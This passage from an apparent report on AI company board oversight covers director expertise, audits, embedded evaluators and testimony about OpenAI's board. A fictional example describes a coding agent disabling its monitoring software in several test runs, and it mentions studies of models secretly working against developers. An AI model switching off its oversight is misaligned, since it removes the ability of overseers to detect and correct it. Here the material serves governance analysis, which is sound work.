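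| Paul Nakasone, OpenAI | Retired general who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command | Misuse in cyberattacks |
| Bret Taylor, OpenAI | Co-founder of Sierra, which sells AI for customer service | Building and selling AI products |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Chief executive and former AI researcher who has published on AI accidents | Evaluations and loss of control |
| Vas Narasimhan, Anthropic | Physician who runs the drug company Novartis | Biology and the safety testing of medicines |
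| Chris Liddell, Anthropic | Former White House official and finance chief of Microsoft | Finance and government |

OpenAI's directors have a wide range of relevant knowledge, but Christiano and Kolter, who know most about model safety, can vote only on the Foundation's board, not the company's. Anthropic's most technically knowledgeable director is probably Amodei, who is also the executive the board is supposed to oversee. Narasimhan's background should help him with biological risks, and he has long experience of deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell. But neither he nor Liddell, the other member of the safety and risk committee, is known for work on AI models.

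Alphabet's directors in recent years have included John Hennessy, a computer scientist, and Frances Arnold, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who engineers enzymes. Both could probably follow a technical briefing in a neighbouring field. Meta's directors have mostly come from business, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and Dana White, who runs the mixed martial arts company UFC. Andreessen and Collison know the technology industry well, but that does not mean they know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

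MSCI's rule would work poorly on these boards. It counts people who lead organisations closely related to AI, so Sam Altman, Taylor and both Amodeis would qualify almost automatically. It might well exclude Nakasone, whose knowledge of cyberattacks is more relevant to catastrophic risk than commercial experience with AI. A better scheme would separately record each director's expertise in evaluations, misuse and loss of control, and note whether the director is an executive and has a vote. It would still not capture what directors have learned since joining.

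### How the gap distorts other indicators

A director who knows little about evaluations can't tell whether a briefing is complete. A survey that asked directors whether they received adequate information could therefore give Birch's better-informed board a lower score than Alder's. Alder's directors could honestly say yes because the slide covered every question they could think of, while Birch's might say no because they knew what else to ask for.

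Counting directors' questions has a similar problem, because a board of novices may ask ten questions about what a term means while an informed board asks one that delays a release. The count is useful only if someone records what the questions were about. A committee with the power to halt a release also needs technical knowledge, since it has no reason to use that power if it doesn't recognise a dangerous result. If the power is never used, an outside observer can't tell from that alone whether the committee missed a danger or executives brought it only safe models.

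A lack of technical knowledge most directly affects directors' self-ratings, because people need some knowledge of a subject to see how much they lack. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, found that people in the bottom quarter on tests of logic, grammar and humour scored at about the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at about the 62nd. Critics attribute part of this gap to statistical effects; for example, people with the lowest scores have little room to underestimate themselves.

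### When ratings fall after training

Elena, a fictional director, rates her understanding of model evaluations at 4 out of 5. She then takes a two-day course and learns that models can perform differently when they recognise a test, and that the number of attempts can greatly change a result. Afterwards she rates herself at 3, although her score on a ten-question test has risen from 3 to 7. Someone who saw only her self-ratings would conclude that the course had reduced her understanding. Her rating fell because the course raised her standard for good understanding by more than it raised her understanding.

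Survey researchers can correct for this with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of fictional people whom every respondent rates on the same scale they use to rate themselves. King and colleagues (2004) used the method to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for how each group rated the fictional people.

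A set for directors might read:

- **Ana** knows that the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities. When a summary describes a result as "below threshold", she takes this to mean that the model is safe.
- **Ben** asks how many attempts the model had and whether outsiders have repeated the test. He isn't sure what result should stop a release.
- **Carla** asks the same questions as Ben. She can also explain why a model might hide an ability during testing, and she says before the meeting what evidence would make her vote against a release.

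Elena rates all three vignettes before and after her course. Her rating of herself can fall in seven positions relative to them: below Ana (1), level with Ana (2), between Ana and Ben (3), level with Ben (4), between Ben and Carla (5), level with Carla (6) and above Carla (7).

| Rating out of 5 | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ana | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 3 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 |
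| Elena's rating of herself | 4 | 3 |
| Elena's position among the vignettes | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

Elena's raw rating falls by one point, but her position rises from Ana's level to Ben's. The same method can compare two boards whose directors have different standards, or the same board in different years.

The vignette method relies on two assumptions. Elena must apply the same standard to herself as to the people in the vignettes, and all respondents must understand each vignette in roughly the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for directors with little knowledge. Before the course, Elena gave Ben and Carla the same rating because she couldn't see why Carla's extra knowledge mattered. The method also fails if she behaves like Ana but believes she is like Ben. Vignettes correct for differences in standards, but they can't make people judge themselves accurately, so a researcher should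 use them alongside a few test questions.

An easier approach is to ask Elena after the course to rate her understanding both before it and now, so that she uses one standard for both ratings. However, she might exaggerate her progress to be polite to the teacher or to justify the two days she spent on the course.

### The dispute over specialist directors

The obvious way to close the knowledge gap is to appoint a director with technical expertise. A specialist can question the safety team directly, notice when a summary omits something important and explain the omission to the other directors. Without a specialist, the board may have to ask executives to explain the weaknesses of their own evidence.

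Tufford and colleagues, drawing on *Specialist Directors* by the law professors Roy Shapira and Yaron Nili, describe two dangers of specialist directors. A specialist who knows only one subject may take little part in the rest of the board's work, so the knowledge stays with that person. Or the other directors may defer to the specialist and stop checking things themselves.

Appointing a specialist could leave a board worse off if the other directors defer to them. Suppose that seven directors each have a 20% chance of noticing that a briefing omits something important, and that they notice independently. The chance that at least one does is 79% (1 − 0.8⁷). If a specialist with a 60% chance replaces one of them and the other six keep looking, the board's chance rises to about 90%. If the other six leave it to the specialist, it falls to 60%.

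But directors without technical training probably miss the same things. In the extreme case, either all seven notice the omission or none does, so a board without a specialist has a 20% chance of noticing it. Adding a specialist triples that chance, even if everybody else defers. The case for specialists is therefore strongest where the other directors would all miss the same problem, which seems likely with model evaluations.

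Most investors EY interviewed did not expect every board to have an AI expert, but wanted to know how the full board was building its knowledge. A few said that expertise should be in proportion to how much the company is betting on AI. By that standard, a frontier developer needs a great deal of it. Egon Zehnder's *Power Steering, Not a Brake* argues that every director should know something about AI, instead of one expert knowing everything. A board can have both an expert and directors who all know the basics, and those directors are less likely to defer blindly to the expert.

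Independence is a harder problem, because people who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. Christiano used to work at OpenAI and was later a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. These ties don't show that either man is lenient. Many people acquire their expertise through such ties, so a rule excluding everyone with links to the industry would exclude many of the people best able to spot a weak test.

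Tufford and colleagues try to measure whether a board uses its specialists' expertise. They call an expert director "integrated" if the director is also independent and motivated, has enough time and holds a formal role on the board. Of their 286 experts, 156 qualified, and 14% of boards had at least one integrated expert. Those who didn't qualify most often lacked a formal role, such as a committee seat. In communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, 41% of boards had an AI expert but only 11% had an integrated one.

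The general idea suits frontier developers better than the exact rules do. A director counts as motivated if they own at least $150,000 of the company's shares or if the company has a share ownership policy for directors. This rule is meant for investors who want directors to care about long-term profits. Owning shares could weaken a director's motivation to address catastrophic risk, since a director with no shares has less to lose from delaying a release. The condition on formal roles is lenient, because a seat on the pay committee satisfies it even if the director has no part in safety decisions.

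Expertise can also go out of date. Investors who discussed MSCI's findings in April 2026 thought that a director's credentials at appointment mattered less than whether the board kept learning. An AI researcher who stopped doing research in 2022 would have missed most of the work on testing autonomous agents. Analysts could record when a director last did technical work, which biographies often include.

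### Why executives may tell a strict board less

A more knowledgeable board might receive less information. Adams and Ferreira (2007) explain why in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, which models a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. The chief executive first decides whether to share information that the board doesn't have. Sharing it improves the board's advice, but an informed board can also intervene more effectively and impose a decision the chief executive dislikes. This risk is greater with a stricter board, so the chief executive may withhold the information.

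A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trade-off. In it, the chief executive gains 10 from good advice on a release and loses 40 if the board takes over the decision. If a fully informed friendly board has a 10% chance of taking over, the expected loss from sharing information is 4, so sharing is worthwhile. If a strict board has a 50% chance, the expected loss is 20, so the chief executive withholds the information. Shareholders may then be better off with the friendlier board because it is better informed.

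Adding a specialist improves the board's advice but also makes the board harder to mislead. If the advice improves only a little and the board becomes much more likely to intervene, the chief executive has more reason to withhold information. An outsider might then see a board with excellent credentials that receives short papers, asks few questions and never changes a decision, and wrongly blame the directors.

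The model assumes that the chief executive can choose what to share, so a right to information weakens its conclusion. Kolter's right to receive the same material as OpenAI's company directors limits what executives can keep from him alone, but it doesn't help if those directors never receive the material either. California requires quarterly reports of staff concerns, which give directors another source of information.

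Adams and Ferreira also find that separating advice from monitoring can help, as in countries where companies have two boards. The chief executive can then speak openly to the advisers without strengthening the monitors. OpenAI's two boards look a little like this arrangement, but most directors sit on both, so an executive who confides in the company's board also informs most of the people who oversee it.

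### Independent advisers and technical staff

A board can also get expertise without appointing a new director. In Deloitte's survey, 36% of respondents said their boards regularly brought in outside specialists, while 10% said they were adding AI specialists as directors. In a foreword to the MSCI paper, Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of large investors, suggests that an independent expert could report to the board regularly.

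Advisers suit a subject as broad as catastrophic risk. A committee could ask a virologist about a biological test and a security researcher about a hacking test, while one specialist director would struggle to cover both. Advisers also have no vote, so directors still make the decisions. But an adviser who works for the company's executives on other contracts may be reluctant to criticise them, and one who sees only the board papers can't check what the executives left out.

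Permanent technical staff would know the company better. They could read test records between meetings, follow up on promises and warn the committee when a result deserved attention. A team of two or three could do far more of this than a part-time director. The knowledge gap could reappear between the directors and their own staff, although these staff would not be responsible for launching a product. They would need protection from the executives, who might otherwise control their pay or their access to the models.

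These arrangements leave better evidence than a biography does. An analyst could ask who hired the adviser, who can dismiss them, whether they saw the original test results and whether they met directors without executives present. The analyst could answer most of these questions from a contract or a calendar. To find out whether the advice reached the directors, the analyst could compare the adviser's written questions with those the directors put to management.

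## Checking a board from inside the company

Someone with access to a developer's records can check much of what outsiders have to infer. They can compare the board papers with the underlying test reports to see whether a summary left out or softened a result. They can work out how long a finding took to reach the directors and what the company decided in the meantime. They can see what directors asked, whether the answers were accurate, and whether staff finished the work the board requested or only marked it as finished.

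A checker who starts with the board papers and works back to the test reports can tell whether the papers were accurate, but will miss any finding that nobody sent to the board. To find omissions, the checker has to pick findings from the testers' own logs, without help from executives, and trace each one to see whether it reached the board.

### Following one finding through the records

Cedar, a fictional developer, promises in its safety framework to tell the board "promptly" about serious findings. In March, its testers give a new coding agent 50 tasks on the company's own systems. In five of them, the agent switches off the software that monitors it. A checker picks this finding from the log and looks for it in later records.

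| Date | Record | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Test log | The agent disabled its monitoring in 5 of 50 runs |
| 6 March | Evaluation report | The same figure, with a warning that the testers tried only simple prompts |
| 13 March | Summary for executives | "Isolated monitoring failures, fix under way" |
| 20 March | Approval for internal use | 300 engineers may use the agent |
| 2 April | Board paper | "No critical findings. Minor monitoring issues" |
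| 9 April | Board minutes | A director asks about the issues, and the board requests a new test after the fix |
| 30 April | Action log | "Closed: fix installed" |
| 14 May | Second test log | No failures in 20 runs |

The summary of 13 March left out both the figure and the testers' warning, so the checker knows whom to ask about the omission. The directors received their paper 30 days after the test and discussed it a week later. By then, engineers had been using the agent for 20 days, so the board could no longer prevent its first use.

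The minutes record the director's question but not the answer, so the checker interviews her and the head of safety separately. The director remembers hearing that monitoring had failed "in a handful of runs", but not that the agent itself had switched it off, which was the most important fact. She had asked the right question and received a true but incomplete answer.

Cedar closed the action two weeks before anyone repeated the test, and the new test was too small. If the fix had done nothing and the agent still disabled its monitoring in 10% of runs, there would be about a 12% chance that all 20 runs were clean (0.9²⁰). With 50 runs, the chance would be only about 0.5%. The directors never asked for the second result, so they share the blame for the weak follow-up.

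An outsider would have seen none of this because Cedar hadn't released the agent. Someone who read only the minutes would have found a question and a follow-up action, both signs of an engaged board.

Tracing a finding shows whether directors learned what the testers knew, but a board can receive an accurate account of a poor test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test.

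### Internal audit

An internal audit team could do this kind of tracing all year. Schuett proposes that its head report to the board, usually through the audit committee, and be independent of senior executives. In his account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. At Cedar, internal auditors could have attended the meetings where staff interpreted the test, then told the directors that the executives' summary was misleading. They could also have taken confidential complaints from the testers.

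Schuett acknowledges that internal audit would slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks internal auditors could have added weeks or months if they had found flaws in that work. Executives may also influence the auditors informally. And the benefits depend on the auditors, few of whom know both auditing and AI. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing.

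Few companies promise anything like this in their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored seven companies at 0% for internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework is subject to the company's general internal audit. It is unclear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check procedures. A large listed company that scored 0% could still have internal auditors who check its accounts but not its models.

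Internal auditors can show what reached the board, but they are badly placed to criticise it. If they found that Cedar's directors had ignored a clear warning, they would have to report this to the same directors, who may also control their budget.

### Third-party compliance reviews

An outside reviewer depends less on the directors' goodwill. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe reviews that test whether a company follows its own framework. They distinguish these from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to limit the risk.

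Finding a suitable reviewer is difficult. The four largest accounting firms have experience of compliance reviews and of handling secrets, but little knowledge of frontier AI. Organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, know frontier AI but have little of that experience. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two. The most basic review they describe relies on documents about how the company intends to govern itself, so reviewers would find nothing wrong at Cedar. A more ambitious version, repeated every 12 months, adds internal reports and staff interviews. Reviewers could then find the misleading summary, and the company would delay certain actions until it had fixed failures in a few key areas.

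The reviewer would still have to decide whether 37 days counts as "promptly". Homewood and colleagues warn that vague commitments can turn a review into box-ticking, and suggest that reviewers list the commitments that need a clearer definition. Cedar could instead promise to tell directors within seven days and before any internal use. Two reviewers would probably agree on whether it had kept that promise.

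G42 scored 90% for external review in SaferAI's study because it commits to annual outside audits of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75% for roughly annual reviews, but the version of its policy that SaferAI scored limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review covers the board only where the company's framework assigns the board a task. It could confirm that directors received a required report, but not that they understood it. The company also commissions the review, and directors would normally be among those who read the detailed results.

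### Audits with different levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose broader audits that cover the whole company, including how it makes decisions, its models and its computing hardware. They argue that an audit of one model can be correct and still mislead, for example if the company uses a more dangerous model internally. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

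| Level | Duration | Evidence about decisions | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Organisation chart, company statements, interviews about reporting lines | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Months | Decision records, escalation logs, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
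| 3 | Several years | Major decisions as they happen, internal safety communications | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Auditors at level 2 would probably discover Cedar's misleading summary, because they compare escalation logs with what staff say happened. Level 1 relies heavily on the company's own statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

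The proposal comes closer to examining the board's conduct than a compliance review does. Auditors could ask for records such as meeting notes and decision logs, and level 3 gives them authority to examine any decision, which would include the board's. But most of the methods concern the company's systems and staff, and no level specifically requires auditors to assess how directors question executives. The board's main role in the proposal is to read the full report, while the public might get a redacted one.

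Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Without such a rule, a board could avoid criticism by withholding its minutes.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

These audits are voluntary, but Illinois's SB 315 will require outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. How much those audits cover the board's conduct will depend on what they test. If auditors use the developer's own framework as the standard, they could check whether the developer kept a promise to inform the board, but could not fault directors for failing to ask questions the framework didn't require.

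California's 2026 laws on AI auditors concern the auditors more than the boards of the companies they audit. Rules for auditors can make their reports more credible, but to judge a board, an auditor also needs the right to see the board's papers and a standard to judge it by.

### What embedded evaluators may see

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic says these evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. At Cedar, that access could include the test log, the evaluation report and perhaps the executives' summary. But most employees can't read board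 papers or attend board meetings, so even evaluators with full employee-level access might not be able to either.

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for unintended behaviour.

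None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers an embedded evaluator's main job. He also objects that they cannot read the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain people. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired think the terms make it easy to hide things. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, is the part of this work most relevant to the board. Although the board is not its subject, the assessment is due to include information on how test results influence release decisions, so it might show what decision-makers received.

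OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes third-party evaluations as evidence about models' critical capabilities and safeguards. A good evaluation could give directors better information without showing how they used it.

Control over publication matters as much as access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve the full text. SaferAI had found that none of the twelve frameworks it scored included a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

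Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from staff conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The same condition on publishing would seriously hinder checking a board, because an interview may be the only evidence of what someone told a director.

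### Bank supervisors in the boardroom

Bank supervisors assess directors' behaviour more directly. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, began examining behaviour and culture at financial institutions after the 2008 crisis, and employs organisational psychologists. Its 2015 book, *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, describes the approach. Staff read documents, survey and interview directors, and observe board meetings. They look at who speaks, how the chair handles disagreement, whether directors consider alternatives and whether anyone challenges the chief executive. They then compare what they saw with what directors said in interviews, and discuss their findings with the board.

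This approach is designed to find problems such as a chief executive whom others are reluctant to contradict, or a group that settles on a decision before weighing the objections. Both can be missing from the minutes, because a unanimous vote is recorded the same way whether directors were persuaded or afraid to speak. At Cedar, an observer would have heard the incomplete answer and seen whether the director pressed for more.

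The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, reviewed governance at more than 100 of them in 2015. Its supervisors read documents, held interviews and attended board meetings. The ECB concluded that many boards needed better debate and more independent challenge of executives. It has since published a guide on governance and risk culture that describes the conduct it expects and gives examples of good practice.

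Observation still relies on judgement. Two psychologists might disagree about whether a quiet director is intimidated or satisfied, and one meeting may not be typical. If supervisors choose banks where they already suspect a problem, they can't use those banks to estimate how common it is. Supervisors also keep most findings about individual banks confidential, so outsiders can't check the judgements or compare one board with another. A good discussion also doesn't prove that the bank takes sensible risks.

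A bank needs a licence to operate, so it can hardly refuse its supervisor. Frontier developers don't need a licence to train models, so an outside observer would generally need the board's invitation or a new law. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano already observe OpenAI's company board, but they aren't outsiders, since both sit on the board of the Foundation that controls the company.

### Privilege, guarded directors and paid auditors

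Companies have legal reasons to keep board records from outsiders. American law protects confidential communications with lawyers made to get legal advice, and showing them to an auditor can end that protection. Homewood and colleagues add that if a review shows a company knew of a possible harm and failed to respond properly, the review could help someone prove negligence in court.

Privilege covers legal advice, not the facts behind it. Cedar could black out its lawyers' comments and still show the checker the test result, the date directors received it and the action they requested. A company could also hire a law firm to conduct the review, which may keep the findings privileged. Keeping them privileged would make it safer for the company to look for problems, but also easier to hide them from the public.

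Another objection is that people behave differently when someone is watching. Directors may ask questions for show, or settle difficult matters by phone before the meeting. Staff may hold back too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the researchers OpenAI fired believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

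Observers can reduce this problem by attending several meetings, interviewing people privately and comparing what they see with records from before the visit. The earlier records help because directors can rehearse questions for a visit but can't easily change what they asked for six months before it. Some change in behaviour is also welcome. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. Directors who read their papers more carefully because an observer is coming will probably have a better meeting, although it will be a less reliable sample of their usual conduct.

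The hardest objection to answer is that the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. A small firm that relies on one large client has a strong reason to be lenient. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money.

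An auditor that wants another contract may go easy on the company that hired it, even if its fee doesn't depend on what it finds. Auditors also have a reputation to protect, and a company gains little from hiring one that nobody trusts, but Brundage and colleagues don't think this is enough to keep auditors independent. They recommend disclosing financial ties, setting waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and finding ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit.

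An experiment with pollution audits in India suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make audits more accurate. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one mattered. Pollution is also much easier to measure than a director's judgement, and a board meeting can't be repeated for a second auditor to check.

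## What later evidence showed about OpenAI's board

In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, former directors and executives testified under oath about what the company's board had known. Courts can compel this kind of evidence, which an auditor would have to request. Together with a law firm's review and some earlier interviews, the testimony makes OpenAI's board a useful test case, because an analyst can score the board on what outsiders could see at the time and compare the scores with what came out later.

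Sworn testimony carries more weight than an interview because witnesses are cross-examined and can be prosecuted for lying, but most of it reaches the public through reporters, who select and summarise it. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable mission for profit, so the verdict doesn't establish whether the former directors described the board accurately.

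### The board as outsiders saw it in 2022 and 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its nonprofit board had nine members. Three were executives: Sam Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other six were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Reid Hoffman, an investor; Will Hurd, a former congressman; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Helen Toner, who researched AI policy at Georgetown University; and Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist.

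The board would have had a mixed score on structure. It controlled the business and could dismiss the chief executive, and no shareholder could replace its members. But it had no publicly known safety committee, and OpenAI didn't publish a safety framework until December 2023.

OpenAI's board would have scored very high for expertise. At least four of its nine directors (Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Zilis) would have counted as AI experts under MSCI's rule. That is 44%, compared with 2% across the companies MSCI studied. Three of the four were the executives whom the board was supposed to oversee.

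Biographies missed some of the directors' ties, although two thirds of the directors were not employees, a sign of independence. Zilis, who sat on the board from 2020 to 2023, had two children with Musk in 2021, which became public only in 2022 (Fortune, 2026). A test of independence from management would not have detected her tie to Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI and later started a competitor. At the trial, OpenAI portrayed Zilis as an ally who kept serving Musk from inside the company. Asked whether passing information to Musk was part of her job as a director, she answered, "Certainly not", according to California Insider.

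### How directors learned about ChatGPT

In a 2024 podcast interview, excerpted in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT and learned about it on Twitter. She repeated this under oath in a video deposition that jurors watched in May 2026, as reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). According to a live account of the trial by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

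Zilis also testified that the board had no notice of the launch and that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern about it. She can't have meant "entire" literally, because the board included Altman, as well as Brockman and Sutskever, who as executives presumably knew about the launch too. If she and Toner are right, the directors who learned late were the ones whose job was to oversee the executives.

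Zilis is not a neutral witness. Musk's lawyers called her to testify and also represented her, and Robertson and colleagues noted that her answers often differed slightly from those in her deposition. But Toner has no known tie to Musk, so the points on which the two women agree are somewhat more credible.

The ChatGPT launch is weaker evidence about the board's engagement with catastrophic risk than its fame suggests. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and built it on a type of model that outside developers could already use. An engaged board might reasonably have left this launch to the executives, but it would still have wanted to decide which launches it needed to hear about.

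### Safety reviews and second-hand information

Toner's more serious claim, made in the podcast, was that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, and that directors therefore could not tell how well those processes worked. McCauley's sworn testimony is similar but less specific. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what the chief executive told them.

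Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave a more concrete example under oath. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said Altman had once wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, which was separate from the board of directors. Altman allegedly said this to an executive, so it isn't direct evidence of what he told the directors.

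Sutskever's deposition, taken in October 2025, shows how a similar allegation reached D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial copy posted on an internet forum, records that he sent them a 52-page memo in 2023. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and included a section on the safety review. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to the lawyer whose opinion was in dispute. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review, he said he didn't know. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, he said he had thought he knew at the time, but only second-hand.

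The directors received the allegation from Sutskever, who got it from Murati. She was describing what Altman had told her about the lawyer's view. A warning can change each time someone passes it on, just as a test result can when executives summarise it.

Altman rejected the general accusation. When Musk's lawyer asked him under oath whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

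The jury also heard from David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour. He said a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion helps define good oversight, but it isn't evidence of what Altman did, because Musk's lawyers had asked him to assume that this happened.

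Toner testified that the internal safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If the methods were that weak, directors reading even a fully accurate report would have learned which checks staff had made but little about how dangerous the model was.

### The WilmerHale review

The board removed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four days later it decided to rehire him, and Toner and McCauley left the board. A special committee of the new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate.

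OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. It concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to Altman's removal, and that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

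Bret Taylor, who chairs the new board, cited the review in his reply to Toner's podcast interview. He said OpenAI was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues, repeated the finding on product safety, and pointed out that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. He did not respond to what she said about ChatGPT or the safety processes.

Toner's account and the review's conclusion can both be true, because WilmerHale explained why the directors acted and Toner described what they were able to know. Directors who receive inaccurate safety reports may have no safety concerns to act on, so their lack of concern isn't reassuring by itself. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the deployment of GPT-4 in India as one of the red flags that led to Altman's removal. This is also consistent with the review if the directors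 saw the deployment as evidence about his candour rather than about the model's dangers.

The summary does not address whether the board's information about safety was accurate. OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders can't check whether the investigators looked into this. Zilis testified that, in her view, the firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he was too far removed from the process to judge its integrity.

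### Failing to get information and failing to seek it

A board can be poorly informed because executives withhold information or because directors don't look for it. If executives are withholding it, the board needs a new chief executive, direct contact with staff or the right to see documents. If directors aren't looking, the company needs directors with more time, knowledge or curiosity. An indicator that records only what the board received would give the same low score in both cases.

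OpenAI's board seems to have had both problems at different times. The evidence on ChatGPT mostly concerns information that executives did not pass on. Toner also said that directors had spent some time trying to set up better structures and processes. In 2023 the independent directors did seek evidence. Sutskever testified that they asked him for screenshots to support his complaints and that the request probably came from D'Angelo.

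The directors appear to have checked too little of what they received. Sutskever's memo suggested several people the board might interview. He did not recall discussing this with other directors, and said that interviewing them himself "didn't occur to me". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience in board matters. Murati, who had supplied the screenshots and later wanted Altman back, testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust. WilmerHale found that the directors acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

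Toner said secrecy was essential because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had known what it was considering. Sutskever gave much the same reason for not sending him the memo. That reason is a reasonable defence for not confronting Altman early, but a weaker one for not checking second-hand claims with the people named in the memo, although each interview would have made a leak more likely. Sutskever can't rule out that another director made inquiries without telling him.

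A dated record of directors' requests would help an investigator tell the two failures apart. Management would be mainly at fault if directors had asked three times for a list of planned releases and received nothing, but directors would share the fault if they had never asked. The public evidence on ChatGPT doesn't include such a record.

### The board after Altman's return

OpenAI's scores for structure rose in 2024. In March the company announced a whistleblower hotline, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and new board committees. It created the Safety and Security Committee in May.

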